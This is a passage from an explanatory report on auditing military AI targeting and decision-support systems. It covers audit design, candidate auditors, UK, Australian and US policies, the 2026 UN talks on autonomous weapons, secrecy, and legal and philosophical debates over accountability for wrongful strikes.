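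By that standard, the module's 12 false alarms in open country are also too many to prove that the army kept its rule there, though they are not evidence that the army broke it. Auditors should decide before testing whether they need to show a breach or compliance. Requiring proof of compliance is more demanding and may call for more images, but it seems reasonable for software that can lead to someone's death.

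The auditors could have discovered the high error rate in towns from the system's outputs alone. They needed the supplier's test data to explain why nobody had noticed it, and the logs to learn that analysts were unlikely to correct the errors.

Auditors should also state in their report when its conclusions expire. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit list the conditions on which its findings rest, such as the model version, and that the findings lapse when those conditions change. An update to the module would therefore require at least a partial new audit. The auditors would not decide whether any particular strike was unlawful. If they came across a strike that seemed to have hit civilians, they would pass the evidence to investigators.

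### Choices in designing a defence audit

The sample audit assumes that someone has already made several decisions. *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence* (Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo, 2024) reviews the literature on AI governance and identifies five areas in which defence organisations face trade-offs: the stages of a system's life, the people to involve, the goal of accountability, the method of auditing and the degree of transparency.

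The goal of an audit affects every other part of it. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish four goals: making people comply with a standard, having them report and explain their conduct, letting others examine the evidence, and imposing consequences. One audit may not serve all four equally well. Analysts might admit to skipping the footage if the auditors only want to improve the procedure, but say much less if their answers could end their careers.

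An audit before a system is fielded can prevent harm, while a later one can examine what people actually do. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, recommends planning routine audits during development, but according to Blanchard and colleagues, its guidelines cover carrying them out only once the system is in use.

Someone also has to turn broad principles into criteria that auditors can check. For example, "AI should be reliable" might become "at most 1% false alarms in each type of area". In *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices*, Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024) propose giving this task to an ethics board that is independent of the defence organisation. The board would include experts on AI, military ethics and law, and representatives of defence institutions, civil society, humanitarian organisations such as the ICRC, and technology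 providers. Members would take part in the decisions, not just give opinions, and would look for rules that everyone affected could accept as fair.

Such a board would be harder to manipulate than a committee of the army's own staff, but suppliers would help write the criteria for judging their own products. The civilians most at risk often live in another country, so other people would have to speak for them. Secrecy may also keep some members from learning enough to judge, and Blanchard and colleagues accept that national security can require narrower participation.

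The choice of measures is just as important. Numbers are easy to compare, but Blanchard and colleagues warn that relying on them alone is likely to produce superficial compliance. If the army in the example counts only how often analysts open the footage, the analysts can meet the target by opening each clip for one second. Auditors would notice this more easily if they also watched analysts work and asked them to explain their decisions.

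Outside auditors are more credible, but internal auditors usually know the system better. Blanchard and colleagues consider third-party audits crucial for suppliers. They quote the Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines, which call it "a red flag" if a vendor refuses an outside or government audit without a very compelling reason. The guidelines refer to audits of a system's outputs, but Blanchard and colleagues would treat a refusal of ethics-based audits the same way.

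Finally, a force must decide how much to publish. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to senior managers and, in some cases, regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public. Blanchard and colleagues add that when a defence organisation must withhold details, it can still disclose how it decides what to keep secret. In the sample audit, the army could announce that the module had failed its limit in towns and that the army had suspended its use there. It would have good reason to withhold a pattern of netting that fools the module, at least until engineers had fixed the weakness.

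## Who can audit an armed force?

The auditors in the sample audit could use secret footage, read six months of logs and question the analysts. Few bodies can demand this much access from an armed force, and most of those that can are part of the force. The table gives the typical position of eight possible auditors in democracies such as the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, though details vary between countries.

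| Candidate | Independence | Legal access to secrets | Technical skill | Power to compel a reply | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit inside the ministry | Low | High | Often the highest | Through the chain of command | None |
| Inspector general | Medium | High, but a minister may block some topics | Medium | Strong over staff and documents | Usually, with secrets removed |
| National audit office | High | High, with exceptions for some intelligence | Strong on records, weaker on AI | Strong over records | Usually, with secrets removed |
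| Parliamentary committee | High, unless the governing party controls it | From almost none to extensive | Low without expert staff | Can summon witnesses | The committee decides |
| Cleared outside experts | Medium, since the ministry picks them | Whatever the ministry grants | High | None | None |
| Supplier's own auditors | Low | Their product, but rarely the force's logs | High | Over company staff only | None |
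| International body | High | Only what the state offers | Varies | None without a treaty | Varies |
| Non-governmental investigators | High | None | Strong on public evidence | None | None, but most publish |

The ministry's own units and the supplier's auditors are too close to the system to audit it independently. An inspector general is a borderline case, because the office usually belongs to the department that bought the system but is outside the chain of command that uses it.

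Such an office can still publish damaging findings. The Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force spent four years examining the conduct of special forces in Afghanistan. The inquiry could force witnesses to answer, but prosecutors could not use those answers against them. Its redacted report, published in November 2020, found credible information about 39 unlawful killings.

The Pentagon's inspector general is more exposed to political pressure. The Secretary of Defense can stop an audit that touches on intelligence or sensitive operational plans if national security requires it, but must then tell Congress why. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the inspector general and more than a dozen others. That December, the acting inspector general published a review of how Defense Secretary Hegseth had shared plans for strikes in Yemen over a commercial messaging app. Hegseth declined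 to be interviewed for the review and sent a written statement instead.

Outside experts with security clearances often have the skill that other auditors lack, but the ministry decides what they see and what becomes public. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot, for instance, is classified. International bodies also need a state's consent. Nuclear inspectors can enter a facility because the state has signed an agreement that lets them in, and no such agreement exists for military AI. The ICRC talks to armed forces about their conduct, but normally keeps what it learns confidential so that they will keep talking to it.

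No candidate does well on every criterion, but a national audit office comes closest. Its main weakness is limited technical expertise, which it can make up for by hiring engineers with security clearances. A group of engineers, however, cannot give itself the legal right to see a ministry's files.

### Using the laws of war as audit criteria

A supreme audit institution is a national audit office, which usually reports to parliament. Beckstrom, the chief data scientist at Norway's audit office, argues in the journal of the institutions' international association that such offices should audit autonomous weapons.

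Beckstrom's argument builds on the work that audit offices already do for parliaments. Only the state may use military force to defend the country, so defence is a central part of public administration. Auditors who examine only the administrative side of defence miss the "combat-near" parts, where its effectiveness first becomes visible. Beckstrom considers secrecy another reason to audit defence, since the public can see so little of it. Beckstrom also thinks a far-reaching ban on autonomous weapons is unlikely because their military advantage is too tempting, so regulation and outside control are the remaining options.

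Auditors also need criteria to audit against. Beckstrom says that once a state has ratified a treaty on the law of war, its auditors can use that treaty. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol suits this purpose well because an auditor can check whether the required weapons review took place.

An audit office could take the idea further than Beckstrom does, in five steps:

1. List every weapon that the force has developed, bought or adopted in the past five years, along with any software that helps to choose targets.
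2. Ask for the legal review of each one, or the written reason why there is none.
3. Compare the dates, since a review signed after the purchase cannot have influenced it.
4. Compare the version that the lawyers reviewed with the version in service.
5. Check whether the lawyers' conditions appear in the instructions that operators receive.

Suppose the auditors list 20 systems. Lawyers reviewed 13 in time and 4 after purchase. They did not review the other 3 because the ministry had decided that software that only recommends targets is not a weapon. Auditors cannot settle that legal question, but parliament would learn how the ministry answered it and which systems went unreviewed as a result.

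Article 57, on precautions in attack, is harder to use. Beckstrom quotes its duties to spare civilians and to cancel an attack if the target proves not to be military, and asks how a machine could fulfil them, but does not propose a test. Auditors could check whether a force has a procedure for verifying targets and use its logs to check whether staff follow it. They would find it hard to judge whether one more check was feasible during a particular attack.

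An audit office that checks only whether a review exists would pass a careless review. To judge the review's quality, the office would need people who understand both the law and the test data. Beckstrom supposes that an algorithm could separate soldiers from civilians with perhaps 99% accuracy and calls that "very good". But in the earlier example, a module with 99% accuracy raised more false alarms than true ones, so the auditors would also need a statistician.

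Legal mandates also limit auditors. Britain's National Audit Office may not question the merits of the government's policy objectives. It could ask whether the ministry had followed its own rules for reviewing an autonomous weapon, but not whether Britain should have such weapons. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, so its auditors would have to audit against national rules such as Directive 3000.09.

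Beckstrom admits that audit offices often avoid the subject of weapons. The legal reviews are still a practical place to start, because an auditor can check them mostly from documents, without second-guessing a commander.

### What three countries have in place

#### The United Kingdom

The main British rules are in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. They apply to every defence project that includes AI, so they cover decision-support systems more fully than Directive 3000.09 does. The document separates what staff "must" do from what they "should" do, and only the first is compulsory. Its main provisions on assurance are these:

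- The executive board of each major part of the ministry must send a senior official an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by "appropriate, auditable evidence".
- Each use of AI must have a risk rating, which combines the likelihood of harm with its impact. The rating determines who has to approve the project, from local managers up to the ministry's second most senior official or, exceptionally, ministers. AI in weapons receives special attention.
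- If a system in operation behaves outside acceptable bounds, staff must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it.
- A separate team must have its own data for verifying a machine-learning model, so that developers do not mark their own work.
- Large or ethically risky projects should have an independent ethics assurance mechanism.

The provision closest to an independent audit, on independent assurance, is only a recommendation. The ministry's cover note also describes the document as "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to do so.

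The first annual statements led to a public report, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). By then, 17 organisations, from the Army to the office that makes sea charts, had each appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer. These officers make sure their organisation has suitable procedures, training and ways to raise concerns, but they do not test or certify systems.

The report summarizes how mature these arrangements are and describes them as "at a formative stage". It names no weapon and gives no error rate, incident count or example of a stopped project. It refers to its own recommendations but does not list them. A reader can therefore learn that a procedure exists, but not whether it has ever found a problem.

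In their statements, all the officers named the shortage of qualified and experienced staff as the biggest challenge. Some organisations also lacked consistent contract terms or the experience to judge what suppliers were offering. An organisation that cannot judge an AI product will also struggle to write a meaningful assurance statement.

The ministry seeks outside criticism through its AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which includes academics, industry and civil society. The panel had met ten times since 2021 and reviewed draft policies and real cases. It gives advice, but the report describes no power to inspect a system or demand an answer.

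#### Australia

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) puts more weight on individuals. One identifiable "Accountable Officer" is responsible for an AI system at each stage of its life. When the system moves to the next stage, for example from purchase to service, the officer must give their successor a record of its risks, limits and controls. This could help auditors a great deal, because they would know whom to ask first when investigating a faulty target profile.

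The policy covers weapons and software that makes recommendations. It requires testing, reviews after incidents, and legal advice on whether a weapon needs an Article 36 review, but it does not require the department to publish any of them. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, follows a separate framework.

The policy relies on existing bodies for outside control: parliamentary committees, the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, a monitor of national security laws, and the national audit office. It does not assign any of them a regular audit of military AI. The intelligence inspector-general did open a preliminary inquiry in 2024 into how intelligence agencies use AI, and a parliamentary committee has considered autonomous weapons in its review of the department's annual report.

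#### The United States

The GAO has the strongest public record of the three countries' outside auditors. It audited weapons testing, the test office and AI guidelines in 2025 and 2026, and in 2020 it warned about the database behind the Minab strike. This work covered policies, programmes and records, and none of it was designed to measure how often a targeting system in use was wrong.

The Pentagon's inspector general has come closer to auditing a particular targeting system. In 2020 it audited the security of the department's AI data, and in January 2022 it published a review of how officials managed the contracts for Project Maven. Neither covered whether Maven labelled people and vehicles correctly.

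| Body | What it examines | Weapons in use? | Public results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Responsible AI Senior Officers | Procedures, training and risk management | Their statements cover AI in use, but they do not test systems | A summary that names no weapon |
| Australian Accountable Officers | The risks and controls of the systems they answer for | Yes, including reviews after incidents | The policy requires none |
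| US inspector general | Contracts and data security, in the two AI reviews above | Maven's contracts, but not its accuracy | Yes, with secrets removed |
| GAO | Test policies, the test office and AI guidelines | AI projects, but not their error rates in combat | Yes |

The British and Australian officers are close to the weapons but report mainly to their own departments. The American auditors publish their reports, but they examine management more than performance. On this evidence, the sample audit in the previous section would go further than anything these bodies have published.

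### What international texts ask for

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), which the United States launched and more than 50 states have endorsed, is not binding. It calls for legal reviews, oversight of high-consequence uses by senior officials, and testing throughout a system's life. It also calls for states to build military AI with methods, data and documents that their own defence personnel can audit. That would make an audit possible, but the declaration gives no role to outside auditors and creates no system for reporting incidents. Australia says its policy settings implement the declaration.

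The UN talks in Geneva have produced more detailed language, though only for autonomous weapons. The December 2025 draft by the group of government experts (GGE on LAWS) said states should carry out legal reviews, review any change that significantly affects how a weapon identifies or attacks targets, run realistic simulations, and take measures against automation bias. It did not mention audits. It encouraged states to exchange their review practices, but only voluntarily and while taking account of national security and commercial secrets.

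The draft's provision on incidents was firmer. States "must" have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of the law of war, and to act on them. But the mechanisms need only be "internal", so a force could investigate itself with no obligation to tell anyone outside. The provision also covers only possible "violations", so it might not apply to an error that broke no law. After a mistake like the Patriot attack on the British Tornado, a state could argue that it had no unlawful attack to report.

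By July 2026, the group had a draft report that went further. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft required testing in "realistic and variable" environments and set requirements for how predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable an autonomous weapon's functions should be. Traceability matters most to an auditor, who cannot reconstruct an engagement without it. The ICRC wanted states to keep these passages and add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

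The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, after more changes. At a preparatory meeting the following week, the group's chair listed measures on responsibility and accountability among the agreed elements without saying what they require (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript). Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), agreed that the report did not fully reflect the progress made but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

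#### The outcome in November 2026

JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The conference works by consensus among 128 states, so opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers was enough to block one, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to binding rules. The expert group will instead "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

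*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how, during the last night of the conference, a plan to negotiate a "protocol" became a plan to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected even to that, and by 3.30 a.m. both the word "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions were gone. Løvold, who favours a treaty, calls the result a non-committal process. The Swiss president of the conference called it a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks.

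National rules will therefore decide who may audit an autonomous weapon until at least the end of 2028. Even a binding protocol might change little for decision-support systems such as Maven, because the group's work covers only autonomous weapons.

### How secrecy limits an audit

Secrecy limits who can audit an armed force and what they can see. Auditors need security clearances, which can take months to get and reduce the number of engineers available. Even a cleared auditor can be refused information, because staff share secrets only with people who need them for their work. An auditor might receive the software that labelled a house as a target but not the intercepted call that led analysts to agree.

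Some of the secrets an auditor may need belong to suppliers or allies. A supplier may treat its training data as a trade secret, so the buyer has to secure a right to audit in the contract. Allies usually share intelligence on the condition that the recipient does not pass it on without permission. Under JSP 936, British officers must satisfy themselves that AI from abroad meets British policy, but they may have to do so without seeing how the supplier built or trained it. Where there are good reasons not to give full visibility, the UK Ministry of Defence asks for "alternative strategies". Testing the system's outputs on British images would be one such strategy.

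Secrecy can also hide an audit's conclusions from the public. In 2018, Australia's national audit office examined the purchase of Hawkei armoured vehicles from the French company Thales. Partly on national security grounds, the attorney-general ordered the office to leave parts out of the published report, including material on whether the vehicles were good value. The policy settings list this office among the outside bodies that oversee military AI.

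#### Closed reports to cleared committees

A closed report is meant to let elected representatives see what the public cannot. The procedure differs between countries, but typically works like this:

1. Cleared auditors examine the system on the force's premises and write a full report.
2. The ministry checks which passages are secret and may dispute facts, but does not rewrite the findings.
3. A small group of legislators, sometimes with cleared staff, reads the full report in a secure room.
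4. They question officials behind closed doors.
5. The auditors or the committee publish a version without the secret passages.

The method works best when the committee has its own experts and enough time. Staff of the US Senate's intelligence committee went through more than six million pages of records on the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. In 2014, the committee published a summary of about 500 pages, which contradicted much of what the agency had said about the programme. The full report, more than 6,000 pages long, stayed classified. CIA employees had improperly searched computers the committee's staff were using, and the agency's director apologised for this.

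Auditing on a parliament's behalf can fail almost completely. Britain's National Audit Office investigated the Al-Yamamah arms sales to Saudi Arabia and finished its report in 1992. The chair of the parliamentary committee due to receive the report withheld it even from most of the committee's members. Nearly all members of Parliament therefore had to accept one colleague's assurance about what the auditor had found, even though the auditor was independent and had access to the files.

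Legislators would find a closed report on targeting software especially hard to act on. Few of them could judge a table of false-positive rates, and they could not show the table to an outside statistician. If a minister told the public that the system was "99% accurate", a legislator who had read that half its alarms were false could not say so without breaking the law or relying on parliamentary privilege.

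Auditors can reduce this problem by deciding what will be public before they begin. If they publish their criteria in advance, the force cannot later keep them secret along with the findings. In the public version of the sample audit, the auditors could then report that the army had failed all four criteria and when they would return, without identifying the module or explaining how to fool it. Someone other than the force under audit should also decide what to remove, because a general's staff may consider a passage that would embarrass the general as secret as one that would help an enemy.

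## Why rely on audits for accountability, and not only on commanders and courts?

Armed forces had ways of holding people to account long before anyone proposed auditing their software. A court martial can send a soldier to prison, a general can lose a command, and a state can owe another state reparation. Auditors can impose none of these. The argument for relying on them starts from errors for which a court may find nobody to convict:

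1. To convict someone of a war crime, prosecutors usually have to prove intent and knowledge. An analyst who honestly mistook a bus for a missile launcher did not intend to attack civilians.
2. Commanders can also be guilty of crimes by their subordinates, but only if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.
3. Many people shape an AI system, and each of them may make a small choice that looks reasonable at the time.
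4. Some of the system's errors may surprise all of them.
5. A strike can therefore kill civilians although nobody had the state of mind that a conviction requires.
6. Auditors can find the fault and require an answer without proving anyone's state of mind.

Suppose a newly retrained module labels an ambulance with a roof rack as a rocket launcher, and a strike kills the medical crew.

| Person | Possible defence | What auditors could still find |
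|---|---|---|
| Engineer who retrained the module | It passed every test in the contract | The test images included no ambulances with roof racks |
| Official who accepted the update | Its overall error rate was within the limit | The contract set no separate limit for protected vehicles |
| Commander who approved its use | The test office had cleared it | Nobody had told the commander about the update |
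| Analyst who approved the label | The score was high and there was no time to look further | The unit's schedule allowed 15 seconds per label |

A court might accept all four defences, and the families would then learn only that nobody was guilty.

Two further legal problems make an acquittal more likely. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, meaning knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is enough for a war crime, and failing to take precautions before an attack is not in itself an international crime (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022, *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*). An officer who skips a feasible check may therefore break the law of war without committing an offence that an international court could try.

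### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because they control it. Matthias argued that if a machine keeps learning while in use, neither can fully predict or control its behaviour, so it would be unfair to blame them.

Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied the idea to weapons in 2007. Suppose an autonomous weapon attacks soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers can say they built it to make its own choices and warned that some might be bad. The commander did not order that attack and could not foresee it. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow believes a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths and concludes that using such a weapon would be wrong.

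In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman rejects this conclusion and argues that our existing moral understanding of war is enough to assign blame for any wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon. Someone who lets a savage dog loose in a playground cannot predict which child it will bite, but is plainly to blame for the bite. A commander likewise controls whether a weapon is released, where and for how long. This argument works well against careless commanders, but less well against one who had good test results, chose a suitable place and supervised the weapon properly, because it is hard to say what that commander did wrong.

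The gap Matthias and Sparrow describe covers fewer cases than the six-step argument, because it concerns only outcomes that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. In the ambulance example, someone could have foreseen the problem, but the failings were spread among four people and no single failing was serious enough for a conviction.

The best-documented military cases are more like the ambulance case. Exercises before 2003 had shown that Patriot's identification equipment was unreliable, and an analyst had recorded changes at the Minab site in 2019. Neither error depended on a machine learning something unexpected. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues more generally that any accountability gap comes from institutions' deliberate or negligent choices, not from the technology. On this evidence, audits are useful mainly because they can connect small failings in different offices,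 and less because AI is hard to understand.

### The moral gambit

Taddeo and Blanchard think that the responsibility gap is real but that people can sometimes close it. They say blame is fair only if a person intended the effect, caused it, understood what might follow and could have chosen otherwise. An unpredictable weapon makes the first three conditions harder to meet.

They find several existing ways of assigning responsibility lacking. Blaming the whole organisation is unfair to members who did not share its intention. Blaming whoever holds the highest rank risks creating a scapegoat, since a general may know less about the weapon than a junior officer. Holding everyone in the network responsible regardless of fault may make them more careful, but it is not meant to establish who deserves blame.

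Their own solution is the "moral gambit". Before using a weapon, a person who understands that it may behave unpredictably voluntarily accepts moral responsibility for whatever it does, including effects that he or she could not foresee. Designers and developers can take the gambit too. Nobody can order someone to take it, and it is not an automatic part of any job. If the weapon then does something terrible, whoever took the gambit cannot use surprise as an excuse, because he or she accepted that risk in advance.

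Suppose an officer is considering whether to release a drone that finds and disables unmanned enemy radars. The officer reads the test reports, learns where the drone might fail, and agrees to take the blame for any damage it does. The officer then releases the drone, and it wrecks a civilian weather station. The officer did not intend this, but chose to use a system that might do it.

#### Why it does not cover lethal weapons

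With a lethal weapon, the officer would be gambling with other people's lives. Taddeo and Blanchard consider the case of civilians simple, because they are immune from attack and using a weapon that selects human targets unpredictably does not respect that immunity.

Many theorists believe that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, which makes them a harder case. Taddeo and Blanchard reply that even if this is true, soldiers give up the right only for killings that are deliberate and militarily necessary, not for those that result from a machine's unintended choice. Taddeo and Blanchard accept that a state fighting for its survival might conceivably meet the requirement of necessity, but think this would rarely happen.

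On Taddeo and Blanchard's view, an unpredictable weapon differs from artillery, which also kills people the gunner never saw, because it leaves the choice of target itself partly to chance. But their boundary between lethal and non-lethal weapons is not sharp. They classify a weapon by its purpose, so a system meant to destroy equipment counts as non-lethal even if it sometimes kills. They require users to reduce that risk as far as possible but leave the acceptable level for later work, and any risk that remains still leaves someone's life to chance.

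#### What auditing does in this scheme

Auditing is the last of eight recommendations for supporting people who take the gambit. The others are interpretable models, assessments of how predictable a weapon is, well-informed decision-makers, traceable records, a justification for each use, measures against accidental deaths, and a process for redress. Audits are meant to make accountability easier, find points where the system might fail, and improve both decisions and redress. The officer could learn from an audit that the drone confuses radars with weather stations, but would still have to decide whether to take the gambit and would still bear the blame.

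The scheme depends on officers choosing freely, which is hard to guarantee in an organisation built on orders. A captain who declines the gambit three times may worry about losing a promotion. Taddeo and Blanchard also address only moral responsibility, not legal consequences, so an officer whose gambit fails could face nothing worse than blame unless the force chose to do more.

### A modest claim and a strong one

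Supporters of audits may claim only that audits help other forms of accountability work, or they may make the stronger claim that independent audits should be the main way to hold armed forces and their suppliers to account.

Taddeo and Blanchard make the modest claim, as do Bo and colleagues. In Taddeo and Blanchard's scheme, audits support individuals who accept responsibility. Bo and colleagues suggest that digital logs and audits could help investigators trace conduct to particular people, but they warn that nobody yet understands well how autonomous weapons affect this task.

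Falco and colleagues come closer to the strong claim when they present independent audits as a practical way to enforce safety demands that would otherwise be unenforceable. But they wrote mainly about civilian fields such as transport, healthcare and finance, and rely on three outside enforcers. Insurers could refuse to cover an unaudited system, courts could treat the lack of an audit as negligence, and regulators could fine a company or close it down. Most of these pressures are weak or absent in defence, so a force could adopt audits without the means to enforce them. States generally bear their own losses in war, courts often avoid judging military operations, and the ministry that would have to regulate a weapon is usually the one that bought it.

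In *Killer Robots*, Beckstrom makes the strongest statement about defence: "We cannot have accountability without external control." This means that external control is necessary, but neither Beckstrom nor the other authors discussed here claim that it is sufficient or more important than a court.

There is still a reasonable case for relying on audits if the aim is to reduce wrongful strikes, because most of that work has to happen outside the courts. In the earlier example, a force hit the wrong target in 60 of its 3,000 strikes. Suppose 57 of these were honest mistakes and three were crimes. A court that worked perfectly would convict people for the three crimes but do nothing to correct the other 57 errors. Auditors could look for causes that all 60 had in common. They could also start before the first strike, whereas prosecutors have to wait for a crime.

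However, an audit report does not punish the people guilty of the three crimes or compensate the 60 bereaved families.

### What the alternatives offer

| Mechanism | What someone usually has to show | What it offers that an audit cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Command responsibility | A subordinate's crime, which the commander should have known about and did not try to stop or punish | Punishment of a person |
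| Duty to investigate | Credible information about a possible violation | An inquiry into one event that can lead to charges |
| State responsibility | A breach of international law by people acting for the state | Reparation that the state owes |
| Supplier liability | A defective product or a broken contract | Money from the company |
| Prohibition | That the weapon is of a banned type | Prevention of any error that the weapon would have made |

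#### Commanders

*Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (West, 2024) defends existing law in detail. West, a Canadian national security lawyer and former army officer, calls concerns about an accountability gap "overblown". The law has never required that someone be criminally liable whenever civilians die, though critics often assume it does. The important question for West is whether AI makes it harder to hold people liable than other weapons do.

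An officer who knowingly uses an AI weapon to commit a war crime is as guilty as one who uses a rifle. In less obvious cases, West would ask whether the commander reasonably understood the weapon, used it as intended and within the law, and fulfilled their duties if it went wrong. A commander who fails any of these tests is liable if a war crime follows. That leaves only unforeseeable failures in which no human is at fault. West accepts that unforeseeable software errors are more likely with AI, but argues that nobody has committed a crime in such cases and that the state can still be held responsible.

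The threat of prison gives commanders a personal reason to question a system, which a list of recommendations does not. But lawyers wrote the doctrine of command responsibility for human subordinates. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), prosecutors must prove that forces under the commander's effective control committed crimes, and a machine cannot commit one. In *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Gerald Mako doubts that commanders have effective control over weapons that operate independently. He still thinks a commander who uses one with foreseeable and serious defects could be liable for war crimes.

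In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) want judges to treat AI systems, including decision-support systems, as "digital subordinates". A commander's duty to train troops would become a duty to ensure the system is properly designed and tested. The duty to intervene would require monitoring the system and having a way to stop it. Discipline would apply to the humans responsible, since punishing software achieves nothing. Developers, procurement officers and operators could also count as commanders of the parts they control, and they too would be liable for what they should have known. A second route to liability would treat people as accessories if they knowingly relied on AI in ways that made unlawful results more likely. Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability, under which a court could convict without proof of fault.

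This would close much of the gap, but courts have not adopted it. Judges would have to interpret "commander" very broadly to include an engineer who wrote code years earlier and cannot stop an attack. Prosecutions of commanders can fail even when the troops are human. In 2016, the ICC convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, over murders, rapes and pillage by his troops in a neighbouring country. Its appeal judges acquitted him two years later by three votes to two, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how little he could do from a distance. Lawyers defending a commander who used an opaque targeting system could make a similar argument.

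*Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, argues that unless lawyers rethink the main pillars of the war-crimes framework, an accountability gap will become inevitable or responsibility will fall on the wrong people.

#### The duty to investigate

West stresses that commanders must investigate alleged violations and punish those responsible, and that failing to do so is itself a breach of international law. This duty applies whatever weapon the force used. Investigators can trace a strike from the first sensor reading to the last order, question witnesses and recommend charges, while an auditor who samples 300 approvals may never see that strike.

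An investigation requires a reported death, whereas auditors can also find errors that nobody has reported. But an auditor who finds that analysts skipped the footage in 57% of cases has not shown that any of those analysts caused a particular death. The main weakness of the duty to investigate is that the force usually investigates itself, which raises the same doubts about military incentives as any internal check.

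#### States

If people acting for a state break the law of war, the state is responsible, even if no one intended the result and no individual is guilty. The first Additional Protocol makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation for violations "if the case demands".

The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which involved no modern AI, shows that criminal responsibility for an error can be hard to assign, but that a state can still compensate victims and discipline staff. The CIA had used a flawed method to locate a Yugoslav military supply agency, and databases of protected sites still listed the embassy's old address. The bombing killed three people. A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia concluded that the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target.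 The committee also considered it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had misinformed them. The United States still paid China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the victims, and described the second payment as voluntary. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

China could insist on an answer because it was a powerful state. A family whose government is weak, or is the attacker, has fewer options. Mako points out that state immunity often blocks victims' lawsuits, and that victims may be unable to obtain classified evidence about how a system works. Even when no individual is guilty, victims must still prove that the law was broken, and Bo and colleagues explain that this can be unclear when an incident was unintended.

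Reed, in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, proposes "imputed accountability", under which a person or institution would have to answer for a violation it did not itself commit, much as a company can be liable for an accident in its factory. Reed argues that individual blame, legal investigation and international politics each fall short, but admits that a working mechanism would be very hard to create.

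Courts and claims commissions also give victims a role that audits do not. According to Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026), the right to a remedy includes a hearing before an independent and impartial body as well as reparation. A bereaved father can bring a claim if the law allows it, but he normally cannot start an audit, question the auditors or appeal against their findings.

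#### Suppliers

Making suppliers pay for defects would give them a reason to find errors before delivery. The Lieber Institute article suggests sharing responsibility among programmers, manufacturers and commanders according to the risks each took on, as product liability law does for civilian goods. Falco and colleagues mention another model, based on workers' compensation, in which victims receive money without proving fault. They believe this would pay victims sooner and encourage developers to document mistakes instead of hiding them.

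Existing law may protect suppliers in wartime. Relatives of people killed when a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 sued the government and companies that helped build the ship's air-defence system. A US appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, holding that the government was immune from claims about combat in wartime and that the companies should not be liable either.

A buyer can still enforce its contract, and audits directly help it do so. For example, the army in the sample audit could withhold payment or demand a repair once it knew that the supplier's combined figure hid a high error rate in towns. But if the army's own database caused the error, making the supplier pay would punish the wrong party.

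#### Prohibition

A ban would prevent errors by any weapon it keeps out of service. The responsibility gap is one reason for a ban, and Leveringhaus (2022) examines two others: that killing by machine is incompatible with human dignity, and that autonomous weapons replace human agency with an artificial substitute. Audits cannot answer either objection, because they can show whether a machine chooses its targets accurately but not whether it is wrong in itself for a machine to choose whom to kill.

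The argument from responsibility is less decisive. Suppose an autonomous weapon would kill 20 civilians by mistake in a campaign where human crews would kill 40. Someone who wants to ban the weapon because nobody would be to blame for its mistakes has to explain why having someone to blame justifies 20 more deaths. Sparrow and others could reply that such comparisons are unreliable before a war, and that states may fight more often if nobody is responsible for what their weapons do. Nobody has the evidence to settle this yet.

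A treaty banning autonomous weapons would not cover decision-support systems. States would also need a way to check that a supposedly supervised drone could not attack on its own. Someone would have to inspect its software and control settings, which is close to an audit.

### Can an audit make an error foreseeable?

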